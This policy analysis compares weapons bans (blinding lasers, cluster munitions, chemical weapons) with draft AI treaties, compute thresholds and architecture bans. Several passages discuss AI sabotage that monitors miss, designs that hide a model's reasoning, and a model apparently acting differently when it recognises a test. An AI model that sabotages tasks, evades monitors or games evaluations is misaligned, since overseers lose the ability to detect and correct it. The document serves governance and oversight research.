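The true rate may be much higher. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the computation needed fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year between 2023 and 2025. After two years at the lower rate, the permitted run could do what takes about 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP today, well above the level at which European law presumes a systemic risk. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* considers a tenfold annual fall possible, but cautions that the estimates are very uncertain and that better data may account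 for most of the progress. If it does, freezing architectures would slow the erosion less than one might expect.

The MIRI draft restricts research for this reason. It also lets the head of the technical body lower the thresholds immediately in an emergency, for up to 30 days without the council's approval. The conditional treaty has no research limits and would depend on the institutes to revise the threshold. Some researchers think the institutes should do this every couple of months.

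Neither remedy works indefinitely. As thresholds fall, inspectors have to monitor ever smaller groups of chips, and eventually perhaps ordinary computers. Research is even harder to monitor. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical researchers, few enough for governments to interview many of them, but a handful of people working on a new kind of AI could go unnoticed. Scher called verifying the research ban one of the plan's weak points.

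### When evaluators disagree or come under pressure

Under the conditional treaty, the American institute would probably run the most sensitive tests of an American model, because other institutes might lack the access and security clearance. The American institute is part of a government that may want the model to succeed. Scholefield and colleagues expect institutes to recognise each other's results, and suggest that an international body might carry out inspections to reduce suspicion. They include no procedure for when two institutes disagree. Development continues until there is a finding, so a disagreement would favour the company developing the model.

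Under the MIRI draft, disagreement between inspectors stops the training run. An American inspector under pressure to approve a model would still need a Chinese colleague to agree. But either side could refuse for commercial reasons, and the draft does not require inspectors to justify a refusal. Each country might hold back because the other could retaliate, but both could also end up blocking everything. If the parties used a whitelist to control architectures, it would be better to require written reasons based on agreed tests and set a deadline for the decision.

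### What a standing ban costs

Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would mean giving up beneficial AI capabilities and would impose costs on industry and financial markets. But they say people could keep using existing models, and the technical body could exempt safe projects, for instance in medicine or self-driving cars. Their main argument is that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify these sacrifices.

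The exemption for existing models makes sense only if they cannot do much to advance AI research. Scher and colleagues judged that this was true of the systems of August 2025, but it would be hard to defend for those of late 2026. They acknowledge that once a model can automate much of AI development, governments have to control its use as well as the training of new models. An agreement written now would probably have to restrict some existing models too, which would make it more burdensome.

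The argument from extinction supports halting all large training runs, but it doesn't automatically justify banning one architecture. The evidence against Astra's design is mainly that it may have weakened a safeguard. But a ban on one architecture would also be much less burdensome than MIRI's ban, because companies could keep training large models with other designs. Weaker evidence could therefore justify it, as long as the permitted designs performed nearly as well.

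No government backs either draft. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) argues that political will often seems missing until a crisis or near miss creates it, and proposes starting with smaller steps. The United States and China would first share limited information, then notify each other of major training runs, and only later negotiate limits. Scholefield and colleagues likewise think the public may respond only to concrete harm, so they want companies to report incidents now. Governments could ask for the architecture in both the training-run notices and the incident reports, which would start a record of how different designs behave before anyone had agreed to ban one.

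## Blinding lasers: a weapon banned before it was widely used

In October 1995, governments meeting in Vienna banned laser weapons designed to blind people, before armies had widely adopted them. The ban is Protocol IV to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that lets its members add a protocol for each new kind of weapon. Members now discuss autonomous weapons under the same treaty. Doswald-Beck (1996), who took part in the negotiations as a lawyer for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), describes them in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons*. She calls the protocol the first ban since 1868 on a weapon that nobody had yet used in battle.

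### The expert meetings

In 1986, Sweden and Switzerland asked an international Red Cross conference to declare it illegal to use lasers against people. A few states interested in such weapons objected, and most of the others thought the weapons were science fiction.

The ICRC then held four expert meetings between 1989 and 1991. At the first two, specialists in lasers and eye injuries examined whether anyone was likely to make the weapons and what the weapons would do to a person. Surgeons and psychiatrists met next to compare blindness with other war injuries, because opponents of a ban argued that it was better to be blinded than killed. The final meeting included 37 officials from 22 countries. They disagreed about whether existing law prohibited deliberate blinding, but the great majority wanted a specific rule against it.

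A laser blinds by destroying parts of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, and even the best hospitals had no proven treatment for this damage. People who suddenly lost their sight often became severely depressed. Some battlefield lasers could permanently blind a person from several hundred metres to a kilometre away, and from several kilometres away if the person was looking through binoculars. The ICRC concluded that soldiers had no way to protect themselves, and it expected the weapons to spread quickly because they were small enough to carry.

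### How the United States changed its position

The Vienna conference was mainly about landmines, and lasers were on the agenda only because Sweden had insisted on leaving room for new protocols. At the last preparatory meeting, in January 1995, 25 countries supported a laser ban and only the United States opposed having one at all. Its delegate said the difficulties a ban would create for legitimate military lasers would outweigh "any arguable humanitarian benefits", according to Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*. Human Rights Watch reported in 1995 that American military lawyers had concluded it was legal to blind enemy soldiers deliberately. The conference was likely to require consensus, so one determined opponent could have stopped the protocol.

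Two portable weapons then came close to mass production. In spring 1995 the Chinese company Norinco advertised a "Portable Laser Disturber" at an arms fair. Its sales leaflet listed "to injure or dizzy the eyes of an enemy combatant" among the main uses. The US Army was about to buy the Laser Countermeasure System, which fitted on an M16 rifle. The system's stated purpose was to find and jam enemy optical equipment, but it could blind people up to a kilometre away. An army legal review had not ruled out using it for that.

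In May, Human Rights Watch published details of ten active or dormant American programmes, and in July, 51 members of Congress signed a letter supporting a ban. On 1 September, three weeks before the conference, Defense Secretary William Perry announced that his department prohibited the use of lasers "specifically designed to cause permanent blindness" and would support negotiations. The announcement also called other military lasers "absolutely vital".

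The medical findings had been published in 1993, so they cannot explain the reversal by themselves. The prototypes showed that American soldiers could soon face these weapons, and a narrow ban would let the Pentagon keep nearly all the lasers it relied on.

### What the protocol forbids

The United Nations' *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) bans the use of laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness, whether as "their sole combat function or as one of their combat functions". The ban covers weapons designed to blind people who are using the naked eye or wearing ordinary glasses or contact lenses. It also forbids transferring these weapons to anyone.

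The words about combat functions settled an argument over what "specifically" meant. The French delegation took it to mean "exclusively", which would have exempted any weapon that could also jam a gunsight. The Americans said it covered weapons with several functions if blinding was one of them, and the ICRC persuaded the delegates to write that into the text. Nobody suggested defining the weapon by its technical characteristics. The ICRC thought such a definition would be extremely difficult to write and would delay agreement.

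Article 3 exempts blindness that is an "incidental or collateral effect" of legitimate lasers, such as those that measure the distance to a target. Britain had worried that its soldiers might face war crimes charges for accidents. In return, Article 2 requires states to take "all feasible precautions" against permanent blindness when using any laser system, including by training their troops.

The exemption also covers lasers used against optical equipment. A laser aimed at a camera may damage only the camera, but one aimed at binoculars passes through them and blinds the person holding them. Doswald-Beck argues that this injury is too direct to count as incidental, but an army that disagreed could find some support in the wording.

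Article 4 defines permanent blindness as a seriously disabling loss of vision with no prospect of recovery, and equates serious disability with visual acuity below 20/200. A person with 20/200 vision has to stand 20 feet from something to see what a person with normal sight can see from 200 feet. The United States had proposed 20/400, which would have required a worse injury to meet the definition.

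John Marshall, a specialist in laser eye injuries, told delegates that neither figure was suitable. Visual acuity measures blurring, which is useful for cataracts, but a laser destroys patches of the retina and can leave gaps in the field of view. He recommended describing what the victim could no longer do. Some delegations insisted on a number to help establish violations, and one said its weapons designers needed one too. The delegates kept 20/200 because it was part of the only internationally recognised scale, although they knew it was a poor fit.

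The protocol measures acuity with both eyes, so a soldier who lost the sight of one eye and kept good sight in the other would not meet the threshold. *Blinding Laser Weapons Must Be Banned Now* (Ratnasabapathy, 1995) describes a possible example from the 1991 Gulf War. An American was holding a range-finder to his left eye when a flash from an Iraqi bunker blinded him. If he lost the sight of only that eye, his injury would fall outside the definition.

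### Why a prediction was enough

Delegates could predict what these weapons would do without seeing them used in a war, because using one as intended would damage eyes and specialists already knew how lasers injure the retina. The main uncertainty was how many armies would buy them, and the Norinco leaflet and the American contract removed much of it.

The injury was also permanent, so armies could not rely on better medicine to repair the harm if allowing the weapon proved to be a mistake. The serious objection that blinding is kinder than killing holds only if soldiers use lasers instead of bullets, and the American prototype was attached to a rifle, so soldiers could have used both.

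Most importantly, the ban required armies to give up very little. Few had blinding weapons, and all of them could keep their range-finders and targeting lasers. Delegates at the same conference also discussed landmines, which were already injuring civilians in large numbers and caused far more public outcry. Yet they completed only the laser protocol, according to SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute. The proof of harm was much stronger for mines, but armies had mines in service and wanted to keep them.

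### Measuring unacceptable injury: the SIrUS project

After Vienna, the ICRC looked for a general way to identify unacceptable weapons. International law already forbade weapons that cause "superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering", but nobody had an objective method for deciding which ones did. In the SIrUS project, named after the initials of that phrase, the ICRC tried to develop one from medical data.

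In *Towards a Determination of Which Weapons Cause "Superfluous Injury or Unnecessary Suffering"*, Coupland (1998), a surgeon at the ICRC, distinguished the effects of a weapon's design from the effects of its use. A rifle's design determines how much energy a bullet can deliver, while the person firing decides whether to aim at one soldier's head or shoot into a crowd. A buried mine takes off the foot or leg of whoever steps on it, so the injury comes from the design.

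The project used military medical studies and the ICRC's records of 26,636 war-wounded patients to establish the effects of ordinary bullets, shells and bombs. It then proposed that a weapon causes superfluous injury if, as a foreseeable result of its design, it meets any one of four criteria.

| Criterion | Ordinary bullets and fragments | Blinding lasers |
|---|---|---|
| A specific disease, abnormal physical or mental state, permanent disability or disfigurement | Not met | Met |
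| More than 25% of victims die in the field, or more than 5% in hospital | Up to 22% in the field; 4.0% (fragments) and 4.6% (bullets) in hospital | Not met |
| Grade 3 wounds, the largest in the Red Cross classification | 8.3% (fragments) and 9.9% (bullets) of patients | Not met |
| No well-recognised and proven treatment | Not met | Met |

Coupland wanted lawyers to consider a weapon's effects before its technology, because manufacturers can design around a technical rule. In 1899, states banned dum-dum bullets, whose exposed lead tip spreads on impact, but a permitted bullet can cause equally large wounds if it travels fast enough. A ban on looped transformers by name would have the same weakness.

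The numerical criteria were less objective than they looked. Read literally, the third would cover ordinary rifles, which sometimes cause grade 3 wounds. Coupland's explanation makes clear he meant weapons that cause them more often than the roughly 10% in the data. The 5% limit on hospital deaths was also very close to the figure for ordinary weapons. Of 2,706 patients with bullet wounds who arrived within a day, 124 (4.6%) died, and another 12 deaths would have put bullets over the limit. Hospital deaths also depend on the quality of care, not just the weapon's design.

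Twenty states, including the United States, Russia, China and Britain, discussed the project with the ICRC in January 2001. *The review of weapons in accordance with Article 36* (McClelland, 2003) reports that some experts criticised the wound classification, but that the main objection was legal. Suffering can be judged "unnecessary" only in relation to a military purpose. McClelland, who reviewed weapons for the British Army, said the criteria provided "only half the equation" because they ignored what a weapon was for.

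McClelland's objection seems right, because SIrUS would have applied medical thresholds to new weapons whose military value no government had yet considered. Protocol IV also does not require an army to weigh military need each time it considers a blinding laser, but the governments that negotiated it had already weighed that need.

*New wars, new weapons?* (Daoust, Coupland and Ishoey, 2002) reports that the criteria failed to win broad acceptance at the meeting. The ICRC had already begun to soften the proposal, asking governments in 1999 to weigh a weapon's medical effects against its military usefulness and to consider whether another lawful weapon could do the same job. In a later guide to weapons reviews, the ICRC still tells governments to look at wound size, death rates, disfigurement and treatment, but it sets no limits. The World Medical Association, which had endorsed SIrUS in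 1998, withdrew its resolution ten years later.

### A ban without inspectors

Ten states at Vienna wanted to ban the production of blinding lasers as well as their use. Four states objected that this would require verification, which the conference had no time to negotiate, and the chairman agreed that inspections would have to be intrusive. The production ban failed, so a country can build and store these weapons without breaking the protocol. An Austrian proposal that members at least consult each other about compliance problems also failed, mainly for lack of time.

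Early compliance was still good. The US Army cancelled its rifle-mounted system in October 1995, although its makers could have argued that it was meant for use against optics. Norinco appears to have withdrawn its weapon from sale. The protocol came into force in July 1998 and had 109 members by April 2018. China and Russia joined within a few years, and the United States in 2009. In 2001 the members extended the parent convention to civil wars. The ICRC's *Second Review Conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* records that they also informally encouraged further work on a way to monitor compliance.

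Laser attacks are alleged to have happened both before and after the ban. In 1997 the CIA wrote that Iranian soldiers had suffered more than 4,000 documented eye casualties from Iraqi lasers during the war of 1980 to 1988, enough to suggest that Iraq had used some lasers specifically to injure people. If so, the weapon had been used more than the delegates in Vienna believed. In 2018 the Pentagon accused Chinese personnel in Djibouti of shining lasers at American aircraft and causing minor eye injuries to two pilots. In 2023 the Philippine coast guard said a Chinese ship had temporarily blinded some of its crew with a laser. China denied both accusations.

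The ban does not cover temporary blindness, which leaves room for dazzlers, lasers that briefly overwhelm a person's sight. American troops used them at checkpoints in Iraq to warn drivers to stop. Doswald-Beck points out that any laser that can dazzle at one distance will blind permanently at a shorter one. Because the ban depends on what a laser was designed to do, two armies could own the same device and only one of them would be breaking the rule.

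No war since 1995 is known to have left large numbers of soldiers permanently blinded by lasers. That is reasonable evidence of restraint, because army doctors would notice such injuries. Inspectors could not count on a similar clue if a company secretly ran a forbidden AI architecture, because the model might operate for years without injuring anyone.

### When the harm is a side effect

An AI treaty modelled on Article 1 would cover only architectures "specifically designed" to hide a model's reasoning. It would probably ban nothing, because developers adopt looping for its efficiency. The phrase "one of their combat functions" would not help, because hiding the reasoning is a side effect of looping, not a function.

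Article 2 is a better model for looped transformers, which, like range-finders, are useful but can do unintended damage. Some delegates in Vienna suggested that armies could switch to eye-safe range-finders. A developer could similarly limit the number of loops, as OpenAI's researchers reportedly did with Astra. But a duty to take "feasible" precautions is weak, since a company could say that a lower limit was not feasible because it would make the model worse.

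The SIrUS approach would be stricter because it covers a design's foreseeable effects, whether or not its makers intended them. Testers could measure how often monitors miss sabotage by today's readable models, then set a limit somewhat above that rate for new designs. They would find it much harder than Coupland did to separate the effects of design from the effects of use. He had thousands of patients wounded by many different people, so individual decisions about where to aim largely averaged out. A treaty body would have only a few frontier models, each trained differently.

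Governments would also object, as McClelland did, if the test ignored a design's benefits. It would be better to decide using the ICRC's 1999 questions: how useful is the design, and could a more readable one do the same job at an acceptable cost?

Extended latent reasoning resembles the blinding laser more than looping does, because anyone who knows how Coconut works can predict, before training it, that people will not be able to read its intermediate steps directly. But this harm may be reversible, unlike a damaged retina, because researchers may learn to interpret a model's internal numbers. Developers could also lose much more from a ban than armies did in 1995, if the savings reported for wordless agents hold up. A ban would be easiest to agree on while few companies depend on those savings. The laser ban also came early, when only a few manufacturers had a weapon ready to sell.

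## Cluster munitions: when field results contradicted the tests

A cluster munition is a shell, rocket or bomb that opens in the air and scatters smaller explosives, called submunitions, over a wide area. Some submunitions fail to explode when they land, and these duds can lie in fields and gardens for years and kill whoever disturbs them. In May 2008, governments adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions, which bans nearly all such weapons. During the negotiations, some states wanted to exempt submunitions that failed less than 1% of the time in tests. Five months before the final talks, a field study reported that the best of these, the M85, failed about 10% of the time in war.

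### The promise of a safer submunition

Campaigners have documented more than 24,800 deaths and injuries from cluster munitions since the 1960s, three-quarters of them from unexploded remnants, according to The Intercept's *Pentagon Inks Massive $200 Million Deal to Buy Controversial Cluster Weapons* (2026). Israel fired an estimated four million submunitions into southern Lebanon during its 34-day war with Hezbollah in 2006. The office coordinating the clearance thought about a quarter had failed to explode, which would have left a million duds. Most were old American types that explode only on impact.

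Israel Military Industries had designed the M85 bomblet to leave fewer duds. If the impact does not set it off, a burning fuse should do so a few seconds later. A typical artillery shell carries 49 of them. British commanders who used the M85 in Iraq in 2003 assumed that 0.74% would fail. According to Norwegian People's Aid, a humanitarian organisation that clears mines, failure rates as low as 1% in tests convinced many countries, including Norway, to buy such weapons.

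Norway began the treaty talks in February 2007 to ban cluster munitions that cause "unacceptable harm to civilians". Britain proposed banning only munitions without a backup like the M85's. Others wanted to add a maximum failure rate, such as 1%.

### Counting duds in Lebanon

*M85* (King, Dullum and Østern, 2007), a study by a bomb disposal expert, a defence scientist and an adviser at Norwegian People's Aid, checked these claims in the field. The three confirmed 19 places where M85s had landed and examined six in detail. At four of the six, a trained team searched the surface and then the soil down to 20 cm.

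The team counted the duds and worked out how many shells had opened overhead. Each shell leaves an empty casing, a base unit and a metal plate, and often a crater. Multiplying the number of shells by 49 gave the number of submunitions. Three sites had enough evidence for a firm figure:

| Site | Shells | Submunitions | Duds | Reported failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near Aytarun, 5 km east | At most 4 | 196 | 19 | At least 9.6% |
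| Near Aytarun, 3 km south-east | 3 | 147 | 17 | 11.5% |
| Bafliyah | 1 | 49 | 6 | 12.2% |

In total, 42 of the 392 submunitions were duds, or 10.7%. King and colleagues left out shells that had opened too low or hit the ground unopened, to measure the submunition and not the shell. Three such shells at Bafliyah left another 43 duds. Including them would have raised that site's rate to 25%.

The sample has a bias in the other direction, because clearance teams knew only about places where somebody had reported duds. A strike in which everything exploded would not have been on their list. But this bias cannot explain the result. If each of a shell's 49 submunitions had an independent 1% chance of failing, 61% of shells (0.99⁴⁹) would leave no duds. The other 39% would leave an average of 1.26 each, so a survey of only those shells would measure a failure rate of about 2.6%.

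The bias would be larger if the failures were concentrated in bad batches. Another clearance group estimated a failure rate of 1.5% to 3% at a different site after a quick search, though it expected a full search to find more. The 10% figure is therefore reliable for the three sites but less certain for all the M85s fired in Lebanon. King and colleagues did not try to calculate an overall average.

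### Why the tests missed it

Norway's 2006 trial was one of the most careful anyone had run. The army fired 192 shells containing 9,408 M85s at a flat range covered in hard gravel, which is ideal for setting off an impact fuse. It found 104 duds, a failure rate of 1.11%. Because of the hard ground, the backup came into play only 35 times. It worked in 26 of them, or 74%, but with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 58% to 86%. Without any backup, the trial would have produced 130 duds instead of 104.

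The backup's design also has a weakness, because it works only if the submunition has armed and it uses the same detonator as the impact fuse. Arming takes a series of mechanical steps driven by the shell's spin, and King and colleagues counted at least 20 things that could go wrong. Some of the duds they examined had fuses bent by scraping against other submunitions on the way out of the shell, and others had lost the ribbon that starts the arming. About half of the duds from Lebanon had armed fully, so both fuses had failed in those.

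More propellant makes a shell spin faster and puts more strain on its parts. In Norway the failure rate rose from 0.92% with the lower charge to 1.47% with the higher one. Israel had guns that could fire an even stronger charge, but the study could not establish which charge Israeli crews used.

War also brings old ammunition, tired crews, rough handling and soft ground, but conditions in Lebanon were fairly good, with well-kept stock, mostly hard ground and gunners who were not under fire. The study gives good reasons to expect a gap but does not show how much each factor contributed, so part of the difference between 1% and 10% remains unexplained.

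### Replies to the study

The manufacturer said that the M85 had a "hazardous dud rate" of 0.06%. This figure leaves out duds that have not armed, on the theory that they are safe. By the same measure, the rate in Lebanon was around 5%, about 80 times the claim. Norwegian researchers then put 93 unarmed M85 duds into cement mixers to imitate rough handling. They expected no explosions, but 18 of the duds went off.

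Some defenders of the weapon argued that nobody could calculate a failure rate without Israel's firing records. The casings make it possible to do so for individual sites, but not for the whole war. Switzerland said it had modified its own version. King and colleagues replied that small changes would not affect most of the causes of failure. That is plausible, but nobody had tried the Swiss version in combat.

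The Norwegian foreign ministry paid for the study while Norway was leading the treaty talks, which is a reason to look for bias. But Norway also stood to lose its cluster shells, which made up 40% of its artillery ammunition. The study sets out the evidence for each site, so a critic could check the counts.

The argument came back in 2024, when Lithuania gave notice that it would leave the convention and cited "significant advancements" in the technology. Norwegian People's Aid's *Notice of Re-release* (2025) reissued the study in response, and said that no new cluster munition on the market or in development meaningfully changed its conclusions. The US Army's new XM1208 shell may test that claim. Its designers aimed for a failure rate below 1%, and the army says the shell has passed all the required tests, but The Intercept reports that there are no public figures from combat.

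### A strike of 10,000 submunitions

An army would need about 204 shells to deliver 10,000 M85s. The number of duds it should expect depends on whose failure rate it believes:

| Failure rate | Where the rate comes from | Duds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | Manufacturer, armed duds only | 6 |
| 0.74% | British planning figure, 2003 | 74 |
| 1.11% | Norwegian trial, 2006 | 111 |
| 10% | Field study in Lebanon | 1,000 |

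A commander who trusted the 1% figure would expect 10,000 submunitions to leave 100 duds, when they would actually leave 1,000. Even 100 duds are a lot for a village to live with. If every type of submunition fired into Lebanon in 2006 had met the 1% standard, about 40,000 duds would still have remained.

Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1% takes at least 299 submunitions, even if none fail, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 5%. In a sample of 10,000, at most 83 can fail. A larger sample only reduces the effect of chance, so an army that fired a million M85s at hard gravel could still not know how they would perform in an olive grove.

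### What the convention exempts

Under Article 1, members promise "never under any circumstances" to use, develop, produce, acquire, stockpile or transfer cluster munitions, or to help anyone else do so. The laser protocol covers only use and transfer.

Article 2 defines a cluster munition as a conventional munition designed to release explosive submunitions weighing less than 20 kg each. It leaves out munitions that release flares or smoke, those made only for air defence and those with electrical or electronic effects. It also exempts a weapon that has all five of these features:

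- It contains fewer than ten submunitions, which limits how many duds one shell can leave. The M85's shell has 49.
- Each submunition weighs more than four kilograms. An M85 is less than a tenth of that weight, and a child can easily pick one up. The minimum also limits how many submunitions fit into a shell.
- Each is designed to detect and engage a single target object, such as a tank. An M85 explodes on whatever it hits.
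- Each has an electronic mechanism to destroy itself if it misses its target. The M85's burning fuse does not count.
- Each also has an electronic feature that deactivates it, in case it fails to destroy itself. It might, for example, stop working for good once its battery runs out. The M85 has nothing like this.

The XM1208 carries nine submunitions, just inside the limit. But the ban would still cover it, because its submunitions explode in the air and spray the area with tungsten fragments instead of each seeking one target.

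These limits would reduce the number of duds even if the electronics were no more reliable than the M85. The same 204 shells could hold at most 1,836 exempt submunitions, and a 10% failure rate would leave 184 duds instead of 1,000.

### Why not a permitted failure rate?

Norwegian People's Aid says the M85 study informed the 2008 negotiations. It is hard to tell how many governments the study persuaded, but it made a strong case against a failure-rate threshold, and the convention does not contain one.

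Compliance with a failure-rate limit would have been hard to check. States would have had to agree on the type of ground, the propellant charge, the age of the ammunition and the weather, then fire thousands of rounds of every type. Armies and manufacturers seldom published their test data, and they could choose how to present it. Britain, for example, had combined a trial result of 2.3% with an earlier 0.74% and reported 1.9%. It is easier to check whether a shell has fewer than ten submunitions, because an inspector can look at the plans or open one.

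A failure rate would also not have counted the people hit by submunitions that worked properly. In 2025, attacks caused 946 of the 1,063 recorded casualties and remnants caused 117, according to Mines Action Canada's *New report documents continued use, production, and enduring contamination* (2026). Perfect fuses would not have prevented the casualties from attacks. The promise of reliability may even have increased the harm. King and colleagues cite a Human Rights Watch finding that it "lulled" British forces in Iraq into using the M85 less carefully.

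Rules about design can fail too. Britain proposed exempting any submunition with a backup fuse, which would have exempted the M85. The requirements for electronics also depend on the parts working, and testing such expensive weapons in large enough numbers would cost too much. States therefore exempted weapons without knowing how often they would fail in war. The limits on number and weight are better because they reduce the harm even if the electronics fail.

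### The parallel with AI evaluations

A rule like Hubinger's, which would let a company deploy a model once tests show that monitors can catch sabotage, depends on the tests predicting what happens in use. The M85's backup fuse illustrates how a good test score can hide a weak safeguard. Suppose a model attempts sabotage in 35 of 9,408 test runs and its monitor catches 26 attempts. Only 0.1% of the runs end in undetected sabotage, but the monitor misses about a quarter of the attempts. If the model attempted sabotage in 10% of its real tasks and the monitor missed the same share, about 2.6% of the tasks would end in undetected sabotage, 27 times the rate in the test. Testers should report how many sabotage attempts the monitor faced, and stage enough of them to measure how often it misses one.

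Testing AI has an extra difficulty because a model may recognise a test and behave differently, as Apollo suspected Astra of doing, whereas a submunition fails on gravel or in mud for purely physical reasons.

The M85's failure rate was ten times higher in war than in tests, but the gap between testing and use could be a different size for AI models, or even run in the opposite direction. Test ranges made the M85 look better than it was, whereas AI testers often try to provoke bad behaviour and may see more of it than users would. Companies can also log a model's work every day and withdraw the model if it goes wrong, while an army cannot recall its duds. However, duds remain on the ground and can be counted, whereas sabotage that monitors miss may leave no trace, so a company's logs could show no problems even when its monitoring is failing.

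### The states outside

The convention has 112 members, and another 12 countries have signed but not ratified it. The United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. The United States instead tried the failure-rate approach, adopting a policy in 2008 to give up its older cluster munitions by 2019 and develop new ones with a failure rate below 1%. Progress was slow, and in 2017 it decided to keep the old ones until it had enough replacements. It signed a $210 million contract for the XM1208 shell in September 2025, and two months later the army was looking for companies that could produce up to 30,000 a year (Military Times, 2025).

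Russia and Ukraine have both used cluster munitions since Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, and the Biden administration supplied some of Ukraine's. Ukraine had 927 of the cluster munition casualties recorded worldwide in 2025. Iran, Thailand and Myanmar, also outside the treaty, used the weapons between mid-2025 and mid-2026. Investigators could not confirm who used them in Mali, a member state, in May 2026.

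Members of the convention may also be drawn into supplying cluster munitions. In August 2026 the US State Department told Congress of a plan to send nearly 50,000 of them from Türkiye to Ukraine through private firms, according to Handicap International's *Wichtigste Erkenntnisse Streubomben-Monitor 2026* (2026). Some of the firms are from Bulgaria, which is a member.

### Members that left

On 6 March 2025, six months after giving notice, Lithuania became the first state to leave the convention. A larger group then left the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel landmines, which had 166 members. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left on 27 December 2025, according to MAG, another mine-clearance charity. Finland followed in January 2026, and Poland left on 20 February, Sandboxx reports.

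All five countries that left the treaty cited the threat from Russia, and they could leave without disputing that landmines harm civilians. Abramson (2026) notes in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* that Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to produce mines again. Ukraine cannot legally leave while it is at war, so it declared a suspension instead. The other members replied that the treaty does not allow suspension either. Landmines killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the highest total since 2020, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026).

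An AI treaty could face the same problem. Good evidence that an architecture is harmful might persuade a government to join, but the government might still leave if it believed a rival was gaining an advantage from the banned design.

### Does stigma work without the main producers?

Members have kept the central promise. Human Rights Watch (2026) knows of no confirmed use by any of them since 2008, and 42 have destroyed their declared stockpiles, which held 179 million submunitions. This was a sacrifice for some members. Britain had fired more than 100,000 M85s in Iraq, and Norway gave up a large part of its artillery ammunition. But few members have since fought an artillery war, where armies are most tempted to use these weapons, and Lithuania left the convention because it feared having to fight one.

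The treaty has also influenced some companies and governments outside it. Elbit Systems, an Israeli arms company, bought the M85's manufacturer in 2018. Elbit then cancelled a new cluster shell, the M999, after investors from member countries objected. Breaking Defense (2019) reported that senior Israeli officials feared Germany's membership could disrupt artillery purchases, even though Israel's newer submunitions left fewer duds. Cluster Munition Monitor (2025) records that Israel and Cambodia, neither a member, have protested when others allegedly used cluster munitions against them.

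A determined government can get round this pressure, as the later history of the M999 shows. Israel had set up a state-owned company, Tomer, that was free to make cluster weapons. The US Army adopted the M999, renamed it the XM1208 and ordered it from Tomer. In December 2025, 138 states backed the annual UN resolution supporting the convention, and the United States voted against it for the first time.

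Stigma seems to have worked best on companies that needed foreign money and customers. Leading AI developers need both, so a treaty could make a banned architecture more expensive even for companies in countries that did not join. The treaty would probably have much less effect on a government that wanted the architecture for its own security and was willing to pay for it.

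## Chemical weapons: banning a purpose and inspecting an industry

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans weapons that rely on substances that factories, hospitals and waterworks handle every day. It took effect in 1997 and has 193 members, including the United States, Russia and China. Members promise never to develop, make, keep, transfer or use chemical weapons, and to destroy any they own. The treaty created the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), whose inspectors check that members comply.

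### The general purpose criterion

Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention defines a toxic chemical as one whose "chemical action on life processes" can kill people or animals, temporarily incapacitate them or permanently harm them. The definition applies regardless of where the chemical came from or how it was made. Every toxic chemical counts as a chemical weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and holds types and quantities that fit that purpose. Lawyers call this rule the general purpose criterion.

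Permitted purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine, protection against chemical weapons, and law enforcement. Armies may also use toxic chemicals in ways that do not depend on their toxicity, for example as rocket fuel. The definition separately covers munitions specifically designed to release toxic chemicals, so an empty bomb can be a chemical weapon.

Chlorine shows how the criterion works. It disinfects drinking water, and the German army used it to kill soldiers at Ypres in 1915. A waterworks that treats 50,000 cubic metres of water a day with two grams of chlorine per cubic metre uses 100 kg a day. A store of six tonnes would last two months, which is consistent with water treatment. A store of 300 tonnes would last more than eight years, and the operator would have to explain what the rest was for. If soldiers strapped one of the cylinders into a steel frame with fins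 and loaded it onto a helicopter, it would be a chemical weapon, even though it held only a small amount of the same chlorine.

The purpose can also depend on who uses a chemical and where. Police may use tear gas on rioters, but armies may not use it as a method of warfare. Ukraine (2026) told the OPCW in March that independent laboratories had confirmed riot control agents in samples from its investigation of Russian attacks. Proving a breach also takes evidence of who released the chemicals and why.

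### Three lists for the inspectors

The criterion covers every toxic chemical but does not specify where inspectors should look. The convention therefore has three lists of chemicals, called schedules, that determine what members must declare and which plants inspectors may visit, though a chemical can be a weapon without being listed.

| Category | Example | Main rules |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: weapons agents with little or no peaceful use | Sarin, a nerve agent | At most one tonne per country, for research, medicine or protection |
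| Schedule 2: chemicals with some peaceful uses | Thiodiglycol, an ingredient of both ink and mustard gas | For most, declaration above 1 tonne a year and inspection above 10 |
| Schedule 3: chemicals that industry makes in bulk | Phosgene, a First World War gas that now goes into plastics | Declaration above 30 tonnes a year, inspection above 200 |
| Unlisted organic chemicals | Methanol | Declaration and inspection above 200 tonnes a year, with a lower declaration threshold for some |

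Chlorine is on none of the lists and is not an organic chemical, so a country does not have to declare its chlorine plants, even though a chlorine bomb is illegal.

The Novichok nerve agents show why the convention needs the criterion as well as the lists. The Soviet Union developed these agents in secret, and none was on any list in March 2018, when attackers smeared one on a door handle in the English city of Salisbury to poison the former spy Sergei Skripal. The attack still breached the convention, because poisoning someone is not a permitted purpose. In November 2019 the members added several groups of Novichok and related agents to Schedule 1, the first change to the lists since the convention began. The change took effect in June 2020, 27 months after the attack.

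Two months later, somebody poisoned the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny with another nerve agent. The OPCW found that it resembled the newly listed Novichoks but was not on the list. A treaty that banned only listed chemicals would not have covered either poisoning.

### From declarations to samples

Verification starts with members' declarations of their weapons and chemical industry. Inspectors then watch the declared weapons being destroyed and visit the declared plants. Eight countries declared stockpiles totalling over 72,000 tonnes, according to Ouvry's *OPCW missions and resilience* (2026). The United States destroyed the last of these weapons in July 2023, 16 years after the treaty's original deadline.

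The OPCW normally plans 241 industrial inspections a year. For 2024 and 2025 it planned only 200 a year, including 130 at plants that make unlisted organic chemicals. Several thousand plants can be inspected, so most will go many years without a visit. Inspectors compare a plant's equipment and records with its declaration and look for signs that the plant has made Schedule 1 chemicals.

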